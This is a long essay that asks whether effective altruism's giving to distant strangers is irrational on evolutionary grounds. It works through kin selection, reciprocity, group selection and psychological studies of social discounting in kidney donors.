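# Is Effective Altruism Rational? Evolved Motives, Genetic Fitness and the Choice of Goals

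## What effective altruism asks and the evolutionary case against it

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others most, and acting on the answer. It is also the name of a movement of people who try to do this. Seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the name in December 2011. Members of the movement tend to work on global poverty and health, animal welfare, or dangers that could end the human species. Many just give money, often to people in poor countries whom they will never meet.

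Some critics use evolutionary biology to argue that this kind of giving is irrational. They say human motives evolved to serve kin, allies and reproduction, so someone who sends a tenth of their income to strangers on another continent works against what humans evolved to want. A common reply is that rationality concerns only how well people pursue their ends, not the ends themselves. Both sides conflate several claims.

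### The project and the duty

The most careful definition of effective altruism comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). It combines an intellectual project, using evidence and careful argument to learn which use of a given amount of money or time does the most good, with the practical project of acting on the findings. "The good" here means wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. More precisely, two worlds containing the same people are equally good if they differ only in which person has which level of wellbeing. This is impartiality, giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests, as opposed to partiality, which gives extra weight to oneself and those close to one. MacAskill holds the impartial view only tentatively, as a first approximation.

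The definition does not say how much anyone must give or that anyone must join in, though many people read such a duty into it. Members of the movement try to do the most good with whatever they have set aside for the purpose, and how much to set aside is a separate question. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 percent wanted no mention of sacrifice in the definition. Ordinary members disagree about duty. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, who were volunteers and so not a proper sample, 56.5 percent described effective altruism as a duty or obligation and 37.7 percent as an opportunity. *Effective altruism*, an encyclopedia entry by MacAskill and Pummer, adds that the project must not violate side-constraints, which are limits on what a person may do even for the sake of a better result, so robbing a bank to pay for vaccines would presumably not count.

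For an argument that giving is a duty one has to go back to Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. Peter Singer, a philosopher, wrote the essay in late 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million people from East Bengal destitute. Its argument runs in five steps:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. If people can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, they ought to do it.
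3. By giving to famine relief, people in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death.
4. Much of what they would otherwise buy, such as new clothes when the old ones are still warm, has no moral significance.
5. So they ought to give that money away, and they do wrong if they keep it.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which an online *Study Guide* to the essay calls the rescue principle. Singer illustrates it with a now-famous case in which a man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. The man ought to wade in even though he will muddy his clothes, because that is insignificant compared with the child's death.

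Singer points out that the principle, though it looks harmless, makes no allowance for distance. A neighbor's child ten yards away and a Bengali whose name one will never know have the same claim to help. Singer concedes that people may be more likely to help someone nearby, but this does not show that they ought to favor that person. People once had a practical reason to start at home, since they could better judge what a neighbor needed, but by 1971 relief workers on the spot could direct aid almost as well. The number of other people who could help does not matter either. If others stand around the pond doing nothing, the man's duty to the child is no smaller. Singer also puts forward a stronger principle, which the argument about famine relief does not need. It requires people to prevent what is bad unless they would sacrifice something of *comparable* importance, so they would have to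 give until giving more would cause them and their dependents as much suffering as it prevented elsewhere.

Singer's conclusion is a moral one, so a reader could accept all five steps and still wonder whether it is rational to do what morality demands. The evolutionary objection concerns this question. It also applies to the members who see giving as an opportunity, since they too spend money on an end that critics think they have no good reason to hold.

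### One donor

GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends those where money goes furthest, estimates that saving a life cost an average of about $5,500 through insecticide-treated bed nets and about $4,000 through preventive malaria medicine. These averages cover grants from 2022 to 2024 and come from *Our Top Charities*, a GiveWell page last updated in September 2025.

A net costs about $6, but saving a life costs far more because most children who sleep under a new net would have survived without it, and because some families would have received a net from somebody else. GiveWell's largest grant to date pays $276 million for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell estimates that people there would have had half of these nets anyway. It expects the grant to avert roughly 67,000 deaths, which is about 1,400 nets, or $4,100, for each death averted.

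GiveWell (2021), in notes on its method revised in November 2025, describes these estimates as often highly uncertain and rounds the cost of saving a life up to the nearest $500. Two grants it made for malaria medicine in March 2024 cost an estimated $3,500 or so per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. The cost will probably rise as donors fund the cheapest opportunities. On November 30, 2026 the funder Coefficient Giving promised a further $3.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, and Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, acknowledged that more funding lowers the good that each extra dollar does. The need is still large. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa.

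A donor who earns $60,000 a year and gives $6,000 of it to malaria prevention is giving the tenth of income that members of Giving What We Can pledge for the rest of their lives. On GiveWell's averages, the gift saves about one life a year, or perhaps one and a half if it all pays for medicine. The donor will never know whose life it was, because nobody can identify the child who would otherwise have caught a fatal infection. The donor's own household has $6,000 less each year, which might have paid for childcare, a larger home or help for a sister's children. Many others do the same. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year and estimates the result at 86,000 lives saved, counting only the grants whose main purpose was to reduce mortality.

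### What the biological terms mean

Natural selection takes place wherever organisms differ in some trait, their offspring tend to inherit it, and the trait affects how many offspring survive to breed. Variants that lead to more surviving offspring become more common over the generations, without anyone planning it. Biologists call a trait that spread this way an adaptation, whether it is physical, like the thumb, or psychological, like appetite, fear and parental attachment.

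Fitness, or genetic fitness, is the expected contribution of an organism or gene to later generations. It is not necessarily connected with health or strength. Because the definition uses expected rather than actual contribution, a vigorous young deer killed by lightning still had high fitness. Since relatives share genes, biologists also speak of inclusive fitness, an individual's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and through relatives, weighted by relatedness. Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton published in 1964, gives the condition under which selection favors helping a relative.

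"Altruism" has two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* warns are easily confused. Biological altruism is behavior that lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, whatever the motive. Psychological altruism is wanting another's good for its own sake, whatever the effect on fitness. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is a biological altruist. A father who gets up at night because he loves his baby is a psychological altruist but not a biological one, since caring for the baby helps him leave descendants. The donor would say the gift is meant to keep children alive, and if so, it is psychologically altruistic. Whether it is also biologically altruistic depends on whether the donor would otherwise have left more descendants or helped relatives leave more.

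Biologists similarly distinguish two kinds of explanation. A proximate explanation identifies the mechanism or motive that produces a behavior now, while an ultimate explanation gives the reason selection favored that mechanism. The proximate explanation for why people eat ripe fruit is that it tastes sweet. The ultimate explanation is that ancestors who sought out sugar left more descendants, so people evolved to enjoy sweetness. For a donor, the proximate explanation might be pity at a news report, Singer's argument, or a friend's example. The ultimate explanation would have to account for why people can feel pity and follow arguments at all.

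Philosophers distinguish ends from means. An end is what an agent aims at, and a means is how the agent brings it about. The donor's end is fewer child deaths from malaria, and the means are the donation to a charity and the bed nets it pays for. Taking suitable means to one's ends is called instrumental rationality.

### Three versions of the objection

Someone who calls the donor irrational on evolutionary grounds may have quite different arguments in mind. The fitness version treats giving as a failure to pursue the goal that people ought to have:

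1. (Fact) Natural selection shaped human beings, their motives included, in ways that spread their ancestors' genes.
2. (Fact) Giving 6,000 dollars a year to unrelated strangers does not spread the donor's genes, and spending it on children or relatives could.
3. (Ought) People should take as their goal what selection shaped them to do.
4. (Ought) It is irrational to spend money in a way that works against the goal one should have.
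5. So the donor's giving is irrational.

An analogy with organs best shows the appeal of this idea. A heart that does not pump blood is a bad heart, because pumping blood is what hearts are for. If people also have a purpose, and evolutionary biology has discovered it, then a person who neglects that purpose has gone wrong in a similar way.

The motive version has no need of any goal that people should have. It is an argument about what they do want:

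1. (Fact) Selection favored concern for kin, for allies and for people who might return a favor, and did not favor concern for distant strangers.
2. (Fact) So nobody really wants the good of distant strangers for its own sake. Those who help them are after something else, such as admiration or relief from guilt.
3. (Fact) Giving 6,000 dollars a year to malaria prevention serves the donor's real ends badly or not at all.
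4. (Ought) It is irrational to pay a high price for something that does not serve one's ends.
5. So the donor's giving is irrational.

In the survival version, the trouble with giving lies in its long-run effect on the number of givers:

1. (Fact) People who give a good deal to strangers raise fewer children, on average, than people who keep their money.
2. (Fact) Children tend to take after their parents in this respect, through their genes or their upbringing.
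3. (Fact) So givers become rarer with each generation, until people who do not give have replaced them.
4. (Ought) It is irrational to live by a principle that eliminates the people who live by it.
5. So the donor's giving is irrational.

Some critics apply the point to societies rather than families, claiming that a generous society loses ground to less generous neighbors. The ecologist Garrett Hardin and the marketing scholar Gad Saad have each made a similar case.

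Evidence can in principle settle the premises marked as facts but not the others, and every list needs at least one of the others to reach its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the general point that one cannot move simply from a scientific account of where moral feelings came from to a claim about how people should live. People can accept the same fact and draw different conclusions from it. Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, accept something very close to the first premise of the motive version, that altruistic feelings evolved for cooperation in small groups. But these two psychologists favor effective altruism, and they see this as an obstacle that people should learn to get around. Singer argued similarly in 1972 about the ordinary view that charity is optional. Societies need their members to refrain from murder and theft more than they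 need them to feed foreigners, which may well be why people condemn a thief and not a miser. Singer thought this explained the ordinary view without justifying it.

### Means, not ends

Supporters of effective altruism sometimes answer the whole evolutionary objection by saying that rationality concerns means, not ends. This reply goes back to David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions and cannot by itself move anyone to act. It affects the three versions of the objection differently.

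The reply to the fitness version is to deny premise 3. If no end is rationally required, then spreading one's genes isn't either, and a donor who does not care about it makes no mistake. A defender of the fitness version would have to show that some ends are rationally required. But by the same reasoning, a neighbor who also earns 60,000 dollars, cares nothing for strangers and gives them nothing makes no mistake either. On this view of reason, Singer could still call the neighbor's conduct wrong, but not irrational.

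The reply does not answer the motive version, because premise 4 of that version is the same standard used in the reply. Proponents of the motive version agree that people should be judged by how well they serve their ends, but they think the donor is mistaken about his own ends. To answer them, one has to show that people can want the good of distant strangers, and want it enough for 6,000 dollars to be a sensible price, which is a question for psychology.

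The force of the survival version depends on what the donor wants. If the donor wants children alive this year not to die of malaria, the number of generous people in 2300 has no bearing on whether the gift serves that end. But an effective altruist aims to do as much good as possible, and on an impartial view good done in 2300 also counts. A way of giving that left the world without givers could therefore be a poor means to the effective altruist's own end, and premise 4 would no longer depend on criticizing anyone's ends.

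## Which kinds of helping natural selection favors

The motive version of the objection starts from the biological claim that selection favored concern for kin and allies but not for distant strangers. Biologists have worked out the conditions under which helping spreads, some of which can be derived in a few lines. Applied to the donor who gives $6,000 a year to malaria prevention, these conditions support most of what the claim implies about behavior, but whether it is right about concern is harder to settle.

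### Relatives

Suppose a gene makes its carriers help whomever they are paired with. Helping reduces the helper's expected offspring by b's counterpart, c, and raises the recipient's by b. If a share p of the population carries the gene and pairs form at random, everyone has the same chance p of getting a helper for a partner, so carriers and noncarriers receive equal help on average. Only carriers lose offspring by helping, so they average c fewer than noncarriers, and the gene declines however large b is. Boyd and Schonmann (2019), in *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions*, trace this point to Hamilton's 1964 paper. Helping can spread only if helpers tend to meet other helpers, which biologists call assortment.

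Kinship is the most common source of assortment, because relatives inherit genes from the same ancestors. Let r, the coefficient of relatedness, be the chance that two partners have the same version of the gene because both inherited it from a recent common ancestor. Otherwise the partner is no more likely to carry the gene than a random member of the population. A carrier's partner is then a helper with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a noncarrier's partner with probability (1 − r)p. The difference is r. So carriers gain rb more offspring than noncarriers from the help they receive, and they lose c by giving help. The gene spreads if

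rb > c

This is Hamilton's rule: helping spreads when relatedness times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the helper.

Suppose that giving away some food lowers a woman's expected number of offspring by 0.1 and raises that of whoever eats it by 0.5.

| Recipient | r | rb | rb − c | Benefit needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her child | 1/2 | 0.25 | +0.15 | 0.2 |
| Her sister's child | 1/4 | 0.125 | +0.025 | 0.4 |
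| Her first cousin | 1/8 | 0.0625 | −0.0375 | 0.8 |
| An unrelated stranger | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | No benefit is enough |

Selection favors feeding the child and, barely, the niece or nephew. It would favor feeding the cousin only if the cousin gained more than eight times what the woman loses. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly joked that he would die for two brothers or eight cousins.

The donor's gift has a far better ratio of benefit to cost than the woman's food. If the child who survives malaria goes on to have four children, and losing $6,000 lowers the donor's own expected number of children by 0.01, the benefit is 400 times the cost. Selection would favor the gift even if the child were only the donor's third cousin, for whom r is 1/128. But the child is a stranger, so r is zero and selection would not favor the gift. Spending the same money on a sister's children would pass the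 test if it raised their expected number of offspring by a total of just over 0.04.

Although humans share the great majority of their genes, r is zero for a random stranger because it measures how much likelier than average the recipient is to carry the gene. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn objected in 1978 that people whom biologists call unrelated share more than 99 percent of their genes, and concluded that genetics did not support the biologists' calculations. But a gene that nearly everyone carries gets no relative advantage from help that goes to everyone, which is why the share p drops out of the result derived above. If 99 percent of people carry a gene, a carrier's sibling has it with probability 99.5 percent. That is half a point above average, and the most anyone could be above average is one point, so r is still 1/2. A random stranger has the gene with probability 99 percent,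 which is exactly average, so r is 0.

Dawkins (1979), in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection*, gives the same answer without algebra. In a population where almost everyone helps everyone, a few mutants that help only close kin would spread, because their help goes disproportionately to other mutants, while the universal helpers' help goes to both types alike. For the same reason, a few universal helpers would not spread in a population of kin helpers. Hardin's argument that universal altruism cannot last uses a similar comparison.

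Not all biologists accept the rule. Nowak et al. (2010), in *Evolution of eusociality*, argued that it almost never holds, and 137 researchers signed a rebuttal. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, think each camp was right about a different version of the rule. If b and c are fixed payoffs, as with the woman's food, the rule is exact only when payoffs add up, so that the value of help does not depend on how the recipient behaves. If b and c are statistical averages over the whole population, the rule is always true, but the averages may shift as the gene spreads and may not measure causes. The dispute matters for explaining ant colonies, but it does not change the donor's case. Under either version, helpers who meet others at random and never recover the cost leave fewer descendants than nonhelpers.

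### People who can return the favor

Helping a stranger can benefit the helper if the two will meet again. The biologist Robert Trivers made this point in 1971, in the theory now known as direct reciprocity. Krasnow and Delton (2016) describe the theory as an account of how animals should trade benefits over time, depending partly on how long the relationship will last.

Suppose two people meet repeatedly, and at each meeting each can pay c to give the other b. After every meeting there is a chance w that they will meet again, so they can expect 1/(1 − w) meetings in all. One of them plays tit-for-tat, which means helping the first time and afterwards copying whatever the other did last. If the other person always helps, he nets b − c per meeting, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. If he never helps, he gets b once and nothing after that. Helping is better if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies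 to

wb > c

The chance of meeting again multiplied by the benefit must exceed the cost. If the benefit is three times the cost, the chance must be more than one in three.

The formula is Hamilton's with w in place of r, but the helper now benefits personally, so over the whole relationship the help is not biologically altruistic. Friends also have to return favors to keep cooperation going, while close relatives can go on receiving help without repaying it (Cosmides, Guzman and Tooby 2019, *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*). Meeting the condition does not guarantee that reciprocity will evolve, because someone who plays tit-for-tat among people who never help loses c at every first meeting and gets nothing back.

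For the donor, w is practically zero. A child in Borno will never meet the donor and does not know that the donor exists.

### People who are watching

A third party may reward the helper instead. The biologist Richard Alexander called this indirect reciprocity, and in *A Biological Interpretation of Moral Systems* (1985) he describes it as what happens when direct reciprocity has "an interested audience." Ann helps Bob, Carol sees it, and Carol later helps Ann because she expects Ann to be a good person to deal with. Ann can benefit even if Bob can't repay her, provided that people who will deal with her later learn what she did.

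Alexander thought this could explain a willingness to help anyone in need, as long as helping requires a fairly small sacrifice. People use small kindnesses to judge whom to trust, so someone who refuses to help may lose more than the help would have required. Alexander thought many charitable contributions were of this kind. He expected such helping to decline in cities and other places where people move often and rarely meet twice, since nobody there rewards the generous or shuns the mean. If people benefit from a good reputation, we should also expect them to try to look more generous than they are, and to urge others to give more than is good for the giver.

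Helping can benefit the helper even if the people watching give nothing back. *Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) reviews theories of partner choice, in which people prefer generous individuals as spouses, friends or business partners. Helpers benefit by being chosen, and people may compete to be chosen by outdoing each other in generosity.

Giving to gain a reputation is a case of costly signaling. People cannot see directly whether a stranger is rich or kind, and anyone can claim to be both. An expensive gift is better evidence, because a poor person could not afford it and a selfish one would rather not make it. But the gift is evidence because it is expensive, and the good it does adds nothing to the signal unless the audience cares about that too. Signaling alone gives the donor no reason to choose bed nets over a college gymnasium, which can carry the donor's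 name. Selection for reputation may well explain much public giving, but it does not predict effective altruism's distinctive practice of choosing recipients by how much the money helps them.

### Groups

Darwin suggested that a tribe whose members were ready to defend and help one another would defeat a tribe of selfish people. Many have since tried to explain human generosity this way. But within the winning tribe, selfish members are protected without taking the risk, so they leave more children than the brave.

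An invented example shows how the two effects can combine. Two groups have 100 members each, with 80 helpers in the first and 20 in the second. Each member has two offspring plus the share of helpers in their group (0.8 or 0.2), but helpers have 0.2 fewer. In the first group, helpers have 2.6 offspring and the others 2.8. In the second, helpers have 2.0 and the others 2.2. The share of helpers falls in both groups, to 79 and 19 percent. But the first group grows so much faster that the share of helpers across both groups rises from 50 to nearly 52 percent.

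The result depends on assortment, as it does with kin. The average helper lives in a group that is 68 percent helpers, and the average nonhelper in one that is 32 percent. That gap of 0.36 takes the place of r, and 0.36 times a benefit of 1 exceeds the cost of 0.2. If people move between the groups until they are 60 and 40 percent helpers, the gap falls to 0.04 and helpers decline overall. Raihani and Bshary note that people, especially women, moved between groups too much for the groups to differ genetically as much as the theory requires.

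Vlerick (2020) argues in *Explaining human altruism* that culture gets around this problem. Newcomers keep their genes but learn local customs, so groups can maintain different norms despite migration. Groups whose norms require cooperation and punish cheats do better than their neighbors, and the norms spread. Once most people live under such norms, ordinary selection among individuals favors those inclined to follow them, because the others are punished. In this account, called cultural group selection, no one has to carry a gene that lowers their own fitness.

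Critics doubt that people copy their neighbors as faithfully as this requires. In some models nonconformists outcompete conformists, and in others conformity makes it harder for helping to evolve. Field studies have also found as much variation in cooperation within one culture as earlier studies had found between cultures, which weakens the evidence that groups differ in the way this explanation requires.

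Even if cultural group selection happened, it would do little to favor giving like the donor's. A group gains from its members' generosity only if the benefits stay in the group, and the donor's money goes to another continent. In *Super-additive cooperation* (2024), Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues modeled repeated interaction and group competition and found that neither reliably supports cooperation by itself. Together they do, but the strategies that evolve often cooperate only with insiders. People behaved this way in the team's experiment in Papua New Guinea.

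### Public and anonymous gifts

The routes give different results for a gift that the donor's friends and colleagues hear about and for one that nobody hears about.

| Route | What it requires | Announced gift | Anonymous gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | rb > c | Not favored: r is zero | Not favored |
| Direct reciprocity | wb > c | Not favored: the child cannot repay | Not favored |
| Reputation, partner choice and signaling | Gains from looking generous exceed c | Favored if the right people notice and the gift is not too large | Not favored |
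| Genetic group selection | Benefits stay in the group, and groups stay different | Not favored: the benefit leaves the group | Not favored |
| Cultural group selection | The same, with norms in place of genes | Favored only if the donor's community rewards giving to outsiders | Not favored |

Even the announced gift is probably larger than natural selection would favor, since someone who gives $600 and mentions it now and then may get much of the admiration that $6,000 would bring. So the fitness version of the objection is roughly right in its second premise, that giving does not spread the donor's genes, though a donor who gets a good spouse or job by giving would be an exception.

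Yet many people give money or blood anonymously, to strangers who will never repay them. Since selection does not favor the behavior itself, it must have another source, perhaps a trait that selection favored for other reasons. There are two main proposals of this kind.

### Sympathy that was cheap to have

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism* gives the example of someone who gets a letter from UNICEF asking for money for children in Darfur and sends a check. The check does nothing for the sender's genes. But early humans may have had little friendly contact with outsiders, so nearly anyone they saw in distress would have been a relative or someone who could return a favor. A mild sympathy for anyone suffering would then have led to almost the same behavior as a sympathy limited to these people, and it would have been simpler to evolve. People now feel the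 same sympathy when they see a photograph of a child in Darfur, much as a taste for fatty food that once kept people alive now makes them overweight.

Similarly, Dawkins suggests that a parent bird follows some rule like feeding anything that squawks in its nest. Cuckoos take advantage of the rule by laying their eggs there, but the rule evolved anyway because most of the squawking came from the bird's own chicks.

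One objection is that early humans did meet strangers, when they traded or feuded with other groups. Another is that people are good at telling who can repay them. They favor kin, cooperate more in public, and cooperate less when a relationship is about to end, so it is puzzling that they still feel sympathy when repayment is impossible. I do not think this refutes the proposal, which was always that general sympathy is weak, and most people do give strangers far less than they give their families. The encyclopedia itself calls such explanations largely speculative, and it is much easier to show that a trait could have evolved in a certain way than to show that it did.

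The proposal also fits the check to UNICEF better than the gift of $6,000 a year. The check is a response to a picture of a child, while the donor who gives $6,000 a year sees no child and chose malaria prevention after looking at estimates of cost per life saved. Some sympathy may lie behind that choice, but getting from sympathy to malaria prevention takes reasoning. Vlerick argues that scientists who study altruism often overlook this conscious reasoning, and that it takes people well beyond the behavior their feelings evolved to produce.

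### A good bet under uncertainty

The other proposal is that generosity to strangers benefits the giver on average because nobody can be sure that an encounter is the last. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) tested this with computer simulations in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*. In each generation the program paired off 500 agents. Some pairs would interact once and others repeatedly, and each agent got a numerical cue that imperfectly indicated which kind of pair it was in. An agent could play tit-for-tat or never cooperate. Agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, with occasional mutations, for 10,000 generations.

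In one set of simulations, agents used the cue to judge correctly whether an interaction was more likely to be one-time or repeated. They could evolve to cooperate more or less often when they believed it was one-time. This rate started near zero, the textbook answer, since cooperating in a single encounter is a pure loss. In the runs where the benefit of cooperating was three times what the cooperator gave up and half the pairs interacted only once, the belief was wrong 16 percent of the time. Agents who held it evolved to cooperate 87 percent of the time if repeated interactions averaged 5 rounds, and 96 percent if they averaged 10. With clearer cues, the belief was wrong only 7 percent of the time, but agents who held it still cooperated 47 percent of the time at 10 rounds.

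Cooperating can be the better choice even when repeated encounters are unlikely. Suppose the benefit is 3, the cost is 1, and the partner is willing to cooperate. In a single encounter, cooperating yields 2 and refusing yields 3, so cooperating yields 1 less. Over ten rounds, cooperating yields 20 and refusing yields 3, so cooperating yields 17 more. If there is a 16 percent chance of ten rounds and otherwise only one, cooperating is worth 0.16 × 17 − 0.84 × 1, or about 1.9 more than refusing. At 7 percent the advantage is still about 0.26, though it disappears if too many partners refuse.

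In another set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed could evolve. With the harder-to-read cues, they evolved to cooperate in about 60 percent of single encounters and to refuse in only 1 percent of repeated ones. Delton and colleagues suggest that the same logic applies to being observed. Because people can rarely be certain that their actions will stay secret, selection may have made them behave somewhat generously even in private.

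The main criticism is that the model's strategies are too rigid. A single refusal ends the whole relationship, because tit-for-tat answers with refusal and the refuser never changes course, whereas real people apologize and forgive. The biologists Luke McNally and Colby Tanner raised this in a letter. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) answered in *Reply to McNally and Tanner* that more flexible strategies would weaken selection for generosity but not reverse it.

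Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, checked this by rebuilding the model and running it with all 750 of the original combinations of settings. The original strategies reproduced the original result. When Zefferman replaced the agents that never cooperate with agents that refuse once and cooperate afterwards, cooperation in single encounters became less common. It virtually disappeared when Zefferman finally introduced a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which overlooks one refusal, and agents that refuse at first, then cooperate, and stop for good if the partner later refuses. Agents even came to refuse on the first round when the cue strongly indicated a long relationship, because a first refusal no longer did them much harm.

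A calculation for the case where agents get no cue supports the same conclusion. With the original strategies, cooperating on the first round was stable, meaning the rival strategy could not displace it, in about 85 percent of 250 combinations of settings. That fell to 64 percent with agents that refuse once and then cooperate, and to zero with the forgiving and shrewd ones.

So Delton and colleagues were wrong that the direction of selection never changes. Their model still shows that reciprocity alone, without any competition between groups, can produce generosity in single encounters, which many had doubted. Whether it did so in humans depends on how readily our ancestors forgave a bad start, which nobody has measured. Zefferman prefers the view that people evolved to pick up whatever norms their society has, which would also explain why generosity to strangers varies so much between societies.

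The bet also seems very different from donating to malaria prevention. The agents in the simulation meet a partner who might later help them, but the donor never meets the child, and the chance of repayment is far below 7 percent. Uncertainty about future meetings may explain why people tip at a roadside restaurant they will never visit again. It could explain the donor only if it had produced a more general generosity that no longer depends on meeting anyone.

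If either proposal is right, the second premise of the motive version of the objection doesn't follow from the first. Facts about what selection favored don't show that nobody really wants the good of distant strangers for its own sake. People who drink diet soda really like its sweetness, even though the taste for sweetness evolved because of sugar. Similarly, sympathy could have spread because it mostly led people to help cousins and neighbors, and still be sympathy for anyone who is suffering.

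## How far people's concern for strangers reaches

The second premise of the motive version doesn't follow from the first, but it could still be true. Psychologists have investigated whether people want the good of distant strangers or always want something else. They ask ordinary people to choose between money for themselves and money for others, and they study the few who make large sacrifices for someone they have never met.

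### The price of a gain to someone else

Most people will give up more for a sister than for a neighbor, and more for a neighbor than for a stranger. Psychologists call this decline social discounting. *Social Discounting* (Jones and Rachlin, 2006) measured how much money people would forgo so that someone else could have $75, and found that the amount fell in a regular way as the other person became more socially distant.

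In the usual version of the task, participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them in the world. Number 1 is their closest friend or relative, and number 100 might be someone they recognize but can't name. A participant might then choose between $155 for herself and $75 each for herself and number 10. If she shares, she gives up $80 so that number 10 gets $75. Further choices lower the $155 in steps of $10, and the point at which she starts to share gives the largest sum she would give up for that person. This sum follows the formula

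v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

Here v is the largest sum she would give up, N is the other person's place on the list, V₀ is what she would give up for someone at no distance, and k measures how steeply her concern falls as N grows. If k were zero, she would treat everyone alike. The sum drops to half of V₀ when N reaches 1/k.

Suppose V₀ is $85 and k is 0.06, round numbers close to the estimates for ordinary adults by Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023) in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns...*. She would give up about $80 (85/1.06) for number 1, $53 (85/1.6) for number 10 and $12 (85/7) for number 100. Her concern falls by half at about number 17.

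Someone who didn't care about near strangers would give up nothing for person number 100, so the $12 counts against the premise. But it is weak evidence, because the money in these tasks is usually imaginary and people may want to look kind to the researcher. Number 100 is also much closer to the participant than a child in Borno, who isn't on the list. If the formula held for the millionth-closest person, our participant would give up about a seventh of a cent for that person to get $75. I doubt it holds that far out, since people do send money to strangers on other continents, but the task doesn't test this.

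Distance can also reduce giving by making people expect a gift to do less good. *Too Far to Help* (Toure-Tillery and Fishbach, 2017) reports six studies, some of them about graduates giving to their old university. People were more willing to give when the recipients were nearby, or merely seemed to be, partly because they expected a gift to have more effect close to home. Some apparent indifference to faraway people may therefore be a mistaken belief about what money can do there.

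### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

A few people give a kidney to someone they don't know. They are a hard case for the motive version, because the recipient is often anonymous and the donor goes through surgery and loses an organ. Admiration isn't an obvious motive either, because other people sometimes frown on such donations (Kalenscher 2017).

Kruti Vekaria and Abigail Marsh, psychologists at Georgetown University, gave the discounting task to 21 of these donors and 39 other people. According to Georgetown University (2017), the donors would sacrifice as much for the 100th person on their list as the others would for the 20th. Vekaria's team wanted to know whether donors feel close to strangers, as they do to friends, or see them as strangers and care about them more than other people do. The team had participants place figures on a screen to show how close they felt to relatives,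 friends, neighbors and others. Donors and nondonors placed them at almost the same distances, so the donors don't mistake strangers for friends. Kalenscher thinks this matters because a donor who blurred the line between self and others might in some sense be helping himself.

Kalenscher also cautioned that the payoffs were hypothetical and that the donors may have answered as they thought a generous person should, since they presumably knew the researchers had chosen them for their altruism.

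Two studies with real payment largely resolve the first doubt. Booysen, Moloi and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising the Social Discounting Task*, randomly assigned 117 undergraduates to do the task with or without real payment and found only weak evidence that payment made a difference. Amormino, Kagel and colleagues (2024), in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, used real payment with 59 kidney donors and 71 other people. The researchers picked one choice at random and paid out a tenth of the amounts in it to the participant and to anyone the participant had chosen to share with. The donors were again more generous.

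The second doubt is harder to remove, but the donors had already given up a kidney before anyone asked them about money. If they cared no more about strangers than other people do, it would be odd for them to have made that sacrifice and then pretended to care in a task about $75.

Rhoads and colleagues, who include Vekaria and Marsh, have the largest sample, with 217 altruists of several kinds and 58 controls. They estimated that k for people who gave a kidney to a stranger was about a quarter of the controls' k. The estimate is loose, and anything from a tenth to two-thirds fits the data. With a k of 0.016 in place of 0.06, the formula gives these sums:

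| Person on the list | Ordinary adult (k = 0.06) | Kidney donor (k = 0.016) |
|---|---|---|
| Number 1 | $80 | $84 |
| Number 10 | $53 | $73 |
| Number 20 | $39 | $64 |
| Number 100 | $12 | $33 |

Since v depends on k and N only through their product, cutting k to about a quarter has the same effect as dividing everyone's N by nearly four. On these numbers, a donor treats person number 100 the way other people treat number 27, which is close to the earlier result. Donors still give up much less for number 100 than for number 1, but they differ from other people almost entirely in how they treat distant people.

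Humanitarian aid workers, liver donors, and people who gave a kidney to someone they had chosen also discounted less than controls. Bone marrow donors and people who had won medals for rescuing others from danger may have too, but the differences were too small to be sure of. By contrast, *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) found that people with damage to one part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, discount more steeply than others. Differences in empathy, personality or number of friends couldn't explain this.

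### Whether they are after something else

A defender of the motive version can say that kidney donors are relieving their own discomfort at the thought of people dying. If so, donors should feel more of this discomfort than other people do. Rhoads and colleagues gave a larger group of 347 altruists and 207 controls a questionnaire about how distressed they themselves feel in emergencies. Four of the six kinds of altruist, including kidney donors, scored lower than the controls. The trait that most consistently set altruists apart was honesty-humility, a reluctance to gain at other people's expense. Rhoads and colleagues conclude that self-focused motives alone can't explain such sacrifices.

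This evidence relies on people's descriptions of themselves. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* reports no difference between kidney donors and controls in self-rated empathy, while a later comparison found that donors rated their concern for others higher than controls did. The earlier paper suggests that people may be bad at judging how they compare with the average person, so I would put more weight on what the donors did than on how they rated themselves.

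Questionnaires also can't rule out that donors give because it makes them feel good. A well-known objection to this explanation is that a person who didn't care whether a stranger lived would get little pleasure from saving one. The pleasure seems to depend on wanting the stranger to live, so it can't easily explain the giving on its own.

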